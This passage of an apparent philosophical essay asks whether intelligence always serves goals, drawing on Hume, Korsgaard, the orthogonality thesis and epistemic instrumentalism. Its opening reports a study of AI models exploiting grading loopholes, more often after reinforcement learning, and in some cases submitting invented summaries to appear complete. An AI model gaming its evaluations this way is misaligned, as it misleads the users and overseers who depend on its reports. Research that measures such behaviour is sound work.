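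Every model they tested exploited loopholes like this at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In every pair, the trained model exploited the loophole more often, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

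A model that turns from the article to the grading code has widened what it treats as relevant, much as Omohundro's robot does when it turns from the board to the power supply, but it hasn't evaluated whether a good grade is worth having. The behavior also responds to what the researchers ask for, as we would expect if it serves a goal. When they told models not to exploit the loophole, or let them give up on an impossible task, the rate of exploitation fell substantially, though not to zero.

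But these are small steps, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately made them possible. It's also unclear whether a model that invents a summary is pursuing a high score or has just picked up a habit of submitting something that looks complete. And a model that reports the empty file also goes beyond the grading rule, by taking into account what the user presumably needs.

### Choosing which experiments to run

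Research is closer to the general's work, because a researcher has to keep deciding what to find out next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models do this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code in every run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialized chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

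They measured how much computing time a model needed to match an expert's result. A model that needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

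Models were still worse than the experts at telling which results mattered. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This judgment of relevance is poor because it gets in the way of the goal, since a researcher who mistakes noise for progress will waste experiments on it.

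In a harder version of four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell the models how the work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. The models responded by making their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 5.0 often built one from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. A model had to work out for itself what doing well would mean, which Cannon calls defining the problem. This is a good part of what Müller and Cannon say the general does, but the model did it to score well on a test that someone else had set.

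Some AI systems now redefine a problem as they work on it but keep the aim they were given. They seem to lie on the continuum of intelligence that Müller and Cannon allowed for, though they are far from general enough to show what a superintelligence would do. The experiments also included no reason to doubt that aim, so the results are weak evidence that the models would keep it under pressure.

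TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose problems worth working on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer in *TASTE*, where they ask models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can rank projects by how much they would help with AI safety. To test Müller and Cannon's inference, someone would have to give a capable model good reasons to think its assigned goal wasn't worth pursuing, and see whether the model kept pursuing that goal.

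## Is reflecting on final goals a skill that serves no goal?

A person who grew up caring only about counting grains of sand, as in Müller and Cannon's example, might one day ask whether counting sand is worth doing. Her question is a better candidate for reasoning that serves no goal than the general's decision to withdraw, which was still a way to win the war. If counting sand is her only final goal, she has no other goal by which to judge the answer. So either she judges by something other than her goals, which would refute Häggström, or she has other goals that she hadn't noticed.

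### Hume and Simon

David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* gives the best-known argument that reason only serves ends. In Hume's example, a merchant adds up his accounts to find out what sum will pay off his debt, so arithmetic influences his actions only by guiding his judgment about causes and effects. But learning that one thing causes another wouldn't move us to act if we didn't care about either of them. Hume concludes that the impulse to act comes from a desire (he says "passion") and that reason only directs it. Reason can't oppose a desire either, because only an opposing impulse could do that.

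His second argument is that a desire can't conflict with reason because it can't be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a desire doesn't represent anything, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Hume accepts that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, or when they choose means that won't work. If he longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, the longing stops when someone convinces him that it isn't. But he says only the belief was mistaken. Without such a mistake, he argues, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

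On this view, the sand counter could discover that she was wrong about sand, but not that she was wrong to want to count it. She may still think she has reasoned her way to a better goal. Hume's explanation is that some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason.

That explanation relies on a hidden goal, so it needs independent support. It does predict that someone who lacked the calm desires could reason as well as anyone and still see nothing wrong with a life of counting sand. Hume's second argument also leaves a gap, because even if a desire can't be true or false, the thought that something is *worth* desiring seems like it could be.

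In *Reason in Human Affairs*, the economist Herbert Simon agreed with Hume about the role of reason. He called reason "wholly instrumental", meaning that we can at best use it to work out how to reach a goal, not which goal to pursue (quoted in Boris Smus's review, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*). In another passage, he says that we can reason only once we have values to achieve and facts about the world (quoted in Spender's *Simon and Knight*, 2024).

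*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) applies the same view to AI, expecting an advanced system to use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless. It allows for strategic exceptions like those Häggström describes. For example, an agent might rewrite its goals so that it always honors contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it.

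### Vague ends and conflicting ends

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and not ends, giving the example of a doctor, who doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. In the twentieth century, the philosophers Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson argued that people do reason about ends, and so they had to explain what such reasoning could be based on. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), a dissertation that attacks the instrumental view, concedes that the view is natural, because it is hard to see what could support a conclusion about what to do except a goal or desire the person already has.

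Wiggins was interested in ends that are too vague to act on. Suppose a woman retires and wants to be useful. She could tutor children, join the town council or look after her grandchildren. Each would be a way of being useful, not a means to it in the way that a train is a means of getting to work. She has to work out which comes closest to what she wants. Until she does, she can't apply the rule of expected utility, because she has no numbers to put into it.

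Professional planners face the same difficulty. According to *Ends and Means in Planning*, a planner may have to make a vague end specific before it can guide a choice. The planner also has to keep in mind things that people aren't actively seeking but would be sorry to lose. For example, a man who burned down his house to get rid of the rats in the cellar forgot that he also wanted to keep the house.

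The retired woman wants to be useful throughout, so she does draw on an end she already has. But that end doesn't settle the answer, and she is making it more specific rather than looking for a means to it. If instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective means, this is a different ability, though it is still "in service of one goal or another", in Häggström's looser phrase. Wiggins's point therefore shows that the usual definition of instrumental intelligence is too narrow, but not that some skill serves no goal.

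Even the paperclip maximizer might have to do some reflecting on its final goal. It would have to decide whether a clip too small to hold two sheets of paper counts as a paperclip. It can't decide by working out which answer leads to more paperclips, because the number of paperclips depends on the answer. The standard thought experiment avoids this problem by assuming that the machine's utility function already gives every outcome a number.

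Kolnai was more concerned with conflicts between ends. Suppose a man has to choose between a research post abroad and staying near his sick father. He values both his work and his father for their own sake. A defender of the instrumental view would tell him to compare how much he wants each option. But he may not know how much he wants each until he has thought about how much his work and his father matter.

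Richardson held that people can settle such conflicts without measuring both ends on a common scale. They can make each end more specific until the two fit together, and then ask whether they can accept the result on reflection. The man might decide that his real aim in research is to finish one project, which he can do from home. Or he might decide that being a good son doesn't require him to be there every week.

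He is drawing on several ends he already has, and any of them could change as he thinks, whereas the utilities in the umbrella example stay fixed. But whatever leads him to revise one end comes from his other ends, apart from a preference for ends that fit together. That preference doesn't rule out much, since the sand counter could satisfy it perfectly by giving up every end except counting sand. An agent with a single, precise goal would have nothing to make specific and nothing to reconcile, so neither kind of reasoning would give it a reason to change that goal.

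### Can instrumental reason stand alone?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard (2008) asks why people ought to take the means to their ends. Most philosophers take this requirement for granted and argue about whether reason requires anything more.

Suppose a woman wants healthy teeth, knows that she needs a filling and doesn't go to the dentist. She seems irrational. But if her end is whatever she wants most, then staying at home shows that her end was to avoid the drill, and she took the means to it. If we describe ends this way, nobody can break the rule that we should take the means to our ends, so the rule can't guide anyone. This is roughly Korsgaard's objection to the tradition that follows Hume. To say that the woman made a mistake, we have to say that she should care about her teeth even when she would rather stay at home.

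Korsgaard concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the means to their ends, "cannot stand alone". She holds that reason can require this only if it also requires people to have certain ends. She also argues that the rationalist tradition can't explain how the principle would motivate anyone. She develops Kant's view, basing both instrumental and moral requirements on the agent's autonomy, its capacity to govern itself.

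According to *Practical Nihilism*, Korsgaard's argument is incomplete. It may show that we can't accept a requirement about means while accepting none about ends. But we could respond either by accepting requirements about ends or by giving up the one about means. Korsgaard assumes that nobody can live with the second option, a kind of nihilism about practical reason, but *Practical Nihilism* argues that it is available to us.

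Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that beliefs and desires alone don't explain how people choose, but he prefers a less ambitious account of choice. He says one advantage of his approach is that it can explain cleverness. A burglar who thinks burglary is wrong can still be very clever about it, which is hard to explain if choosing an end means endorsing it.

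Häggström's paperclip maximizer needs only this kind of cleverness. Korsgaard's argument concerns what agents ought to do, and a machine could be extremely good at making paperclips whether or not it ought to make them. The argument matters here because, if there are ends that everyone ought to have, the sand counter can reflect well or badly on her goal by a standard that doesn't come from any end she already has. Kolnai, Wiggins and Richardson don't need such a standard, and their examples don't provide one.

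### Understanding what is right without wanting to do it

Dung's main reply to Müller and Cannon is that a superintelligence might understand such a standard perfectly and not care about it. He bases this reply on goal integrity, and compares the machine with someone who wants their football team to win. If that goal changed, they might join the other side, so they have a reason to keep it.

Dung also considers evidence that intelligence and morality are correlated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose Hitler.

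The philosopher Peter Railton suggests more generally, based partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Engineers then couldn't easily remove one from an AI without damaging the other. If he is right, that would count against Hume's prediction, because people without the calm desires would also reason less well. But the two deficits could have a common cause, and psychopaths can be good at many kinds of reasoning.

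*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Railton and calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be a problem for the orthogonality thesis, but it supports Häggström's view of intelligence, because the paper ties learning to the organism's needs and gives no example of an organism questioning them.

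According to Dung, anyone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis has to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks current AI is evidence against such a requirement. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to collect almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing programs learned to circle indefinitely because this earned points, and they were very good at it. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle the full range of real-world tasks whatever reward it was trained on.

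An obvious objection is that people do revise their final goals. Dung has two answers. The first is that people's final goals could be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. This seems too narrow. It would make the man's love for his father a means to something like food, and there is little reason to believe that apart from the wish to save the theory. The second is that many AI systems get their goals from a training process that is independent of their reasoning, which may not be true of people, so intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but not in humans.

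That is a reasonable defense of the claim about AI, but Häggström's claim is about all intelligence, and the defense leaves the human case open. Dung's main reply even helps Müller and Cannon on this point. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can correctly work out what it ought to do, and this has no effect on what it wants. Then its moral conclusions are correct or mistaken for reasons that have nothing to do with paperclips. It might find this understanding useful for predicting and manipulating people, but that usefulness wouldn't be what made its conclusions correct.

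### Do people ever revise a final goal?

Several LessWrong readers doubted that the human examples involve final goals. One described someone who wants chocolate, reads how much fat it contains and decides against it. The person has changed a goal, but only because they care more about being thin. The reader thought that most of what people call goals are instrumental, and that people find their final goals hard to identify.

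Another reader applied this to someone brought up to make paperclips. As a child, the person may have made them to please a parent or to survive in a strange household. When they leave home they stop, because paperclips no longer get them what they wanted. The same could be true of the sand counter.

This account is plausible in many cases, but the reader also thought that we can't learn people's final goals just from watching what they do. If so, their behavior can't show that their final goals stayed the same either. To support this account of the sand counter, we would need evidence that she had wanted approval all along, such as her losing interest in sand whenever nobody praised her.

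A third commenter described ethical reasoning as weighing some of one's desires against others. These desires ultimately come from instincts, many of them social, which aren't consistent. Thinking about the same situation in different ways can produce contrary desires, so people have to work out what they want overall. In the commenter's view, reasoning can't create an entirely new desire. If someone says it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, we can keep asking why, and the answers have to end in something we already find desirable.

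The commenter borrowed another example from Stuart Russell. In suicide chess, the pieces move much as they do in ordinary chess, but the aim is to lose them. Nobody could work out which game they ought to play from how the pieces move, and the commenter thought we can't work out what to aim for in life from the laws of physics either.

This is close to Hume's view, and it describes Kolnai's conflicts quite well. The banana example is less convincing as an argument against reasoning about ends. Scientific explanations also must stop somewhere, often at something that just seems right, and we don't usually infer from this that scientists are only weighing their desires. The example shows that reflection needs a starting point, but that could be a judgment about what is good instead of a desire.

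The commenter's story about a simulated world, in which a win for white at Go frees everyone from prison and a win for black means eternal torture, also applies to the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list. A person in that world would care about keeping promises only because a bad reputation might make it harder to help white. The idea that winning by superior play is more honorable would mean nothing to them. They would agree that some goals are better than others and think theirs was the best.

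The story makes single-mindedness easy to imagine, and shows that a person can understand an ethical consideration and set it aside without being stupid. But this person has already judged that saving billions of people matters more than honor, and could explain why. If they learned that the prison was a hoax, they would stop caring about the game. Their goal would survive reflection because it is a good one, given what they believe, so the story doesn't show whether a bad goal would too.

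The commenter also suggested that an AI might not get around to the question in time. It could destroy all life, fill the galaxies with supercomputers and prove every possible theorem about Go, and only 30 million years later reflect and realize that Go doesn't matter. The commenter didn't believe this would happen, but used it to show that an ability to reflect is no protection if the agent is busy with other things.

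One reader took Müller and Cannon to be claiming that a broadly intelligent agent can't keep a narrow goal, because reasoning about the goal would make it unstable. The reader offered a counterexample, AIXI-tl, which is a version of AIXI, the mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI-tl would still need far too much computation to build, but it is simple enough to reason about. It would be superintelligent, and its goal would never change.

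Another reader answered that AIXI can't be an example of a system that reasons about its goals and keeps them, because it can't reason about its goals at all. VCM added that the same point is in the paper. The reader's answer seems right, because AIXI never compares one reward function with another.

The AIXI example does show that an agent can be superb at reaching goals without being able to question them. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. If questioning goals adds nothing to that score, either questioning goals isn't part of intelligence or the formula is incomplete. Müller and Cannon would say the formula is incomplete, and AIXI gives their critics no independent reason to disagree.

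Another commenter thought that agents with a programmed utility function would find reflection on goals pointless. Someone who is lost has to think hard about whether they have seen a mountain before, and a map and satellite navigator would make that unnecessary. Similarly, an AI with a utility function already has a number for every option, so it only has to work out what its actions will lead to. If this is right, people reflect on their final goals because they don't know exactly what those goals are. But a navigator helps only if someone has entered the right destination, and the sand counter is wondering whether its final goal is the right one.

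### Would moral truths change what an agent wants?

So far, most of the replies depend on the idea that only an existing goal can move an agent to change its goal. Häggström identifies three theses that would together defeat this:

- **Moral realism.** There are objective moral truths.
- **Moral cognitivism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are. (Philosophers often use the word for something weaker, the view that moral statements can be true or false.)
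- **Moral internalism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth will act on it.

Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, we should expect a superintelligent paperclip maximizer to give up its goal of making paperclips, unless that goal happens to be morally right. He is skeptical, but doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

To picture the alternatives, Stuart Armstrong suggested imagining an AI's final goal moving among all possible goals as the AI reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only on the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There could also be an intermediate number of places where it can settle, or it might never settle.

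Dung reports figures on two of the theses from a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, about 65 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26 percent toward anti-realism. They split more evenly on internalism, with 41 percent for and 45 percent against. If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. The survey had no question on whether we can know moral truths, though Dung says that few philosophers in current debates doubt it.

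Dung then argues that even internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. Many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others allow that a stronger motive can override the moral one. Dung therefore focuses on the strong version, on which *anyone* who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it.

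The usual objection to this version is that there could be an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good ethical advice but feels no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Strong internalists don't usually deny that she could exist, but they say she isn't making genuine moral judgments. When she says "ought", she may mean only what other people call right, or may not fully grasp the concept.

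Dung points out that we could say the same about a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for such a machine. It implies only that the declaration wasn't a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting".

This is a good answer to an internalist whose claim is about what counts as a moral judgment. It is less clear that it answers Häggström's third thesis, which is about how knowing the moral truth would affect an intelligent agent. An internalist could also say that if the professor doesn't fully grasp the concept of "ought", she fails to understand something, and a superintelligence should understand more than she does. Dung replies that she lacks the right motivation, and that this has nothing to do with her intelligence. Much of the disagreement between internalists and their opponents is about whether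 understanding and motivation can be separated this neatly.

A realist might argue instead that moral truths are like mathematical ones. We can't observe either, and a machine capable of taking over the world would certainly know mathematics. But a false mathematical claim usually leads to a contradiction, whereas a bad set of goals can be consistent. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays knows exactly how much it will hurt and doesn't contradict himself. If he is making a mistake, more information and better logic wouldn't reveal it to him. He would need a further ability to recognize what is worth caring about, and Hume denied that reason has this ability.

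### Is a machine with pointless ends intelligent?

Some writers think that this further ability is part of what "intelligent" means. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) say that a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do isn't really intelligent, however sophisticated its methods. Russell has proposed that machines should try to find out what people want, and remain uncertain about it, instead of pursuing a fixed objective. Wright and Sparks welcome this but want machines to go further and assess for themselves which ends are worth adopting, because people sometimes want things that aren't good.

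The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took a similar position when she debated Russell. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a machine that used up all the universe's energy on a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, and that it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones.

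The same account concludes that Russell and Mitchell were using the word "intelligence" for two different things. Russell meant the power to influence the future in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. This seems largely right, though Mitchell was also talking about the ability to understand incomplete instructions, which a machine could have without being friendly. One reader compared such a machine to a person who discovers that they don't want what their parents wanted them to want. That person may well stick with their own desires.

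Deciding that the paperclip maximizer isn't intelligent doesn't change what it can do, so the definition doesn't make it any safer. It also doesn't show that there is a skill of judging ends. Wright and Sparks's proposal assumes that there are good reasons to adopt some ends and not others, and that a machine could recognize them. If that is true, the skill exists whether or not we count it as part of intelligence.

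### Which reading does it satisfy?

Reflection on final goals is *usable*, since someone who has thought about what is worth wanting may choose a better career. It may also have been *selected*, if people who could reconsider their aims did better than those who couldn't, but it could equally be a by-product of reasoning about other things.

It is harder to say whether the sand counter *uses* her reflection for a goal. A defender of Häggström can say that she wants to do whatever is worth doing, and that this is the "immovable goal" VCM wondered about. People ask for advice about how to live and regret years they think they wasted, which is some independent evidence that they want this. But a wish to do whatever is worth doing has very little content until reflection supplies some, and it would fit any conclusion she reached. Explaining her reflection this way is uncomfortably like writing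 down the stone's utility function after watching the stone. On the *used* reading, then, it is unclear whether her reflection is a counterexample to Häggström's view.

The case that reflecting on final goals serves no goal is strongest on the *governed* reading, where the question is what makes the reflection good or bad. People chose checkmate as the aim of chess, and they could have chosen losing all one's pieces, as in suicide chess. If moral realism is true, by contrast, nobody chose what makes a goal worth having, and the sand counter can be right or wrong about it regardless of what she wants. Korsgaard's required ends would have much the same effect. If Hume is right, the most she can do is make her ends clearer and more consistent, and those ends set the standard for doing that well.

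This requires less than Häggström's Tall Order. There must be truths about which goals are worth having, and some agents must be able to recognize them, but the truths don't have to motivate anyone. Even the unmoved professor would be a counterexample. She may do philosophy for the salary, so she uses her skill for a goal, but neither her salary nor anything else she wants determines whether her conclusions are correct. Reflection on final goals is therefore goal-free on the *governed* reading if such truths exist. Most metaethicists lean toward thinking they do, but too many disagree for this to be the clear counterexample Häggström asked for.

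## Is forming true beliefs always in the service of a goal?

Philosophers disagree about whether there are truths about which goals are worth having, but hardly anyone doubts that there are truths about the weather. Forming beliefs about ordinary facts may therefore be a clearer case of a goal-free skill than reflecting on final goals. Suppose that ten minutes into a murder mystery, the butler mentions a wound he hasn't been told about, and a man watching can't help working out who did it. The man wishes he hadn't, because he was looking forward to the ending. His reasoning took intelligence, but it gave him knowledge he didn't want.

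The man was epistemically rational, meaning he believed what his evidence supported. Epistemic instrumentalists hold that believing on the evidence is rational because it serves one's goals, but they disagree about which goals. Intellectualists say these are epistemic goals, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, and that a rational belief is one reached by following rules that promote them. Pragmatists say the rules have to promote whatever the person wants, such as money or a quiet life. Intellectualists can easily explain why it was rational for the man to suspect the butler, provided he had the goal of believing the truth about the murder. Pragmatists will find this harder to explain, because the belief spoiled his evening.

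The view appeals to philosophers who want to explain what people ought to believe without relying on facts that science couldn't study. W. V. Quine called the study of how we should form beliefs a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking" (quoted in Brössel, Eder and Huber, *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*). An engineer can work out which bridge design will hold without claiming that anyone has a duty to build bridges.

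### Kelly's objection

Thomas Kelly raised the best-known objection in 2003. One of his examples is a film he hasn't seen, whose ending he deliberately tries not to find out. If he overheard someone describe the ending, he would have good reason to believe it anyway. There are also many facts he doesn't care about at all, such as whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. His argument, which a Harvard seminar handout called *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) examines in detail, goes roughly like this:

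1. If epistemic instrumentalism is true, a person has reason to believe something only if believing the truth about it would serve a goal that the person has.
2. On some matters a person has no such goal, and on others the person would rather not know.
3. Someone who comes across strong evidence on one of these matters still has reason to believe what it supports.
4. So reasons to believe don't depend on the person's goals, and epistemic instrumentalism is false.

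Kelly adds that evidence gives a person the same reason to believe something however they found it. Someone who stumbles on proof that Russell was left-handed has as much reason to believe it as a biographer who spent months looking for it.

Most people seem to agree with Kelly about what to believe in such cases, though many don't accept his description of them. In *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, Basil Müller (not the Müller who wrote with Cannon) and Rodrigo Díaz gave people short stories about trivial facts. In one, a reliable friend tells Nancy, who has no interest in the subject, that the state beverage of Delaware is milk. Participants who accepted the main conditions of the story tended to agree that she ought to believe it, and their average rating was about 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. But 109 of 189 participants in the first study, and 174 of 301 in the second,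 rejected at least one condition. In the second study, 106 people thought that the character preferred true beliefs to false ones on the subject. Müller and Díaz didn't test cases like the film, where the person wants not to know.

James Willoughby, himself an instrumentalist, also thinks real cases are rarer than they look. In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (2022), Willoughby discusses Max, who is avoiding news of last night's television finale when a colleague shouts that a character has died. Refusing to believe it would offend the colleague, and most people care about that, but Max could avoid giving offense by nodding. A cleaner example, also from Willoughby, is a Max whose only goal is to believe that the character is still alive.

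### Is there a goal that evidence always serves?

Some instrumentalists reject Kelly's second step because they think believing what the evidence supports promotes a goal that everyone has. Richard Foley suggested that people are naturally curious and want true beliefs for their own sake. Ernest Sosa made the weaker proposal that, all else being equal, we would prefer each of our beliefs to be true. Kelly's film example is compatible with Sosa's proposal, because a person could have this preference but care more about enjoying the film.

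That doesn't help with trivial facts, where no stronger goal is competing with the truth. In *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism* (2023), Willoughby also doubts that a preference for truth is universal. People vary a lot, and some don't even want to go on living, so it would be surprising if everyone preferred truth. He adds that, other things being equal, we would also prefer to win a game of chess, but we don't treat reasons to play well the way we treat reasons to believe, so the preference can't explain why evidence seems special.

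Another difficulty is that the only sign that Max has this goal is that he believes what he hears. We would need other evidence of it, and everything else he does suggests that he wants not to know.

Many philosophers say that belief aims at truth, so it might seem that anyone who believes something about the butler has the goal of believing the truth about him. The Harvard handout gives Kelly's reply that belief can aim at truth without giving the believer that goal, just as hearts aim to pump blood but having a heart doesn't give anyone the goal of pumping blood.

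### Could the belief be useful later?

Mark Schroeder argued that a true belief might serve a goal later. Knowing the state beverage of Delaware might help someone win a large prize in a quiz. Even a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to a chain of other mistakes, one of which stops somebody from buying the shoes she wants. If any chance of promoting a goal counts as a reason, then there is nearly always some reason to believe the truth.

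Willoughby objects that reasons like this are everywhere. A *false* belief about Delaware might also turn out to be useful, and nobody thinks that this is a reason to ignore one's evidence. Schroeder has to explain why the possible benefits of accuracy matter more than those of error. If he can, Willoughby argues, that explanation will answer Kelly without the quiz.

Willoughby's own version of instrumentalism is more modest. He compares following the evidence with being healthy. Few people pursue health for its own sake, but it helps with a career, a marriage or a game of basketball, so nearly everyone has reason to be healthy whatever else they want. Accurate beliefs are useful in even more ways, since people need them to find food, keep their friends' trust and plan years ahead.

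Willoughby accepts that this usefulness has limits. If Max wants only to believe that the character survived, he has no reason at all to accept his colleague's word. According to Willoughby, philosophers think he has one because treating evidence as binding works so well in ordinary life that they extend the habit to cases where it doesn't apply.

This may well be the best form of instrumentalism, because it explains why people care so much about evidence without requiring a universal goal. But Willoughby adds that an instrumentalist can still observe that Max failed to believe what his evidence supported. The instrumentalist denies only that Max had any reason to do better. So Willoughby and Kelly agree that Max's belief is poorly supported, whatever Max wants, but disagree about whether that gives him a reason to change his mind.

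### Rules, groups and goals that people ought to have

Hilary Kornblith pointed out that people need accurate beliefs to weigh the costs and benefits of any choice, even between two toasters, so a habit of following the evidence will help them whatever they want. Adam Leite suggested on the instrumentalist's behalf that accepting a rule of following the evidence could serve a person's goals overall, even if a particular belief doesn't.

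Willoughby replies that if following the rule this time will help Max keep a good habit, then he has an ordinary instrumental reason to follow it, and we didn't need to mention rules. If it won't help him at all, then whatever reason he has to follow it isn't instrumental. Willoughby imagines that Max knows he is about to die and wants only to finish work, go next door and watch his show. Max has almost no time left in which good habits could matter, but the colleague's words are just as good evidence as they would be if Max had 50 years to live.

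Michelle Dyke based reasons for belief on the goals of groups rather than individuals. A community may want its members to be accurate, which gives each member a reason to follow the evidence, even those who don't share that aim. This fits science and journalism quite well, but it works less well for a castaway who has left every community behind. If he sees smoke on the horizon and concludes that there is no fire, he has made a mistake, and it is hard to see how the aims of a distant society could make it one. In Müller and Díaz's second study, people's agreement that the character's group valued evidence had no significant relation to whether they thought the character ought to believe.

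On Stephen Grimm's social account, we should keep our information in good order because other people might need it. Someone may one day want to know about Russell's handedness, for example. The Harvard handout's objection is that this asks too much, since we have no duty to avoid crumpling a sheet of paper just because someone might need it.

Christopher Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen appeal instead to the goals that a person *ought* to have. In Steglich-Petersen's example, someone with a chemical kit for repairing a lawn ought to want to know whether the kit harms the environment, so they have reason to believe the evidence that it does. He thinks evidence about a matter of no practical importance permits belief but doesn't require it.

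Müller and Díaz found some support for this approach. When they compared several explanations at once, only whether participants agreed that the character should prefer to follow the evidence predicted whether they agreed that she ought to believe. But participants might agree that she should prefer to follow the evidence because they already think, like Kelly, that everyone should follow it. The approach also doesn't help Häggström much, because instrumental intelligence concerns the goals an agent *has*, which don't include a goal that Max ought to have but lacks.

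### Can means and ends explain what evidence supports?

Brössel and colleagues defend instrumentalism without attributing any hidden goal to Max. They compare reasons to believe with financial reasons. There is a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket if buying it maximizes the buyer's expected gain, whether or not the buyer wants money. Similarly, evidence gives someone a reason to believe something relative to the goal of believing the truth about it, but they should act on that reason only if they have that goal.

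They give the example of a man with strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful, who will be happier if he goes on trusting her. Doing so would be epistemically irrational, but rational given what he wants.

Brössel and colleagues use arguments about degrees of belief to show that evidential support is a matter of means and ends. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that it will rain and also 60 percent confident that it won't. They would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. Together the bets cost $1.20 and are certain to return $1. Following the rules of probability avoids this kind of loss, but someone might not care about losing money.

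A newer argument takes accuracy as the goal. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the gap between each degree of belief and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and add up the results.

- Confidence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain: 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains
- Confidence of 0.5 in each: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, whether or not it rains

Switching to 0.5 and 0.5 would make the person more accurate in every possible case. Degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability never have this defect, and all others do. So obeying these rules is a means to accuracy.

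This connection between means and ends is real, but it covers only part of what evidence does. Two people can follow the rules of probability and still draw opposite conclusions from the butler's remark because they started with different assumptions. Brössel and colleagues define support by a person's own rational degrees of belief, so we can't use their argument to tell which of the two read the clue correctly.

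Kelly replies more directly that only the goals a person actually holds affect what is instrumentally rational for that person. Brössel and colleagues answer that one can judge a purchase financially without assuming that the buyer wants to be rich. That seems right, but it means that the goal of truth in their account needn't belong to anyone. It specifies the standard we are using to judge the belief.

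### What is a fact worth?

We can calculate how useful information is and compare this with how well it supports a belief. The value of a piece of information is the amount by which it raises the expected utility of a decision:

**Value = Σ P(E) × (best expected utility after learning E) − (best expected utility now)**

Here E is something the person might learn, P(E) is its probability, and Σ adds up all the possibilities.

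In the umbrella example, the chance of rain was 0.3 and the better choice was to leave the umbrella at home, with an expected utility of 7. Now suppose the person can get a perfect forecast for free. If the forecast is for a dry day, they leave the umbrella at home and get a utility of 10. If it is for rain, they carry the umbrella and get 6.

- With the forecast: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8
- Without it: 7
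- Value of the forecast: 1.8

Suppose the person instead has only an old barometer. It has a one in three chance of reading high, which would lower their estimate of the chance of rain to 0.2, and a two in three chance of reading low, which would raise it to 0.35. Both are too low to justify carrying the umbrella, so the person will leave it at home either way. The expected utility is 8 after a high reading and 6.5 after a low one. These average 7, the same as without the barometer, so the barometer is worth 0.

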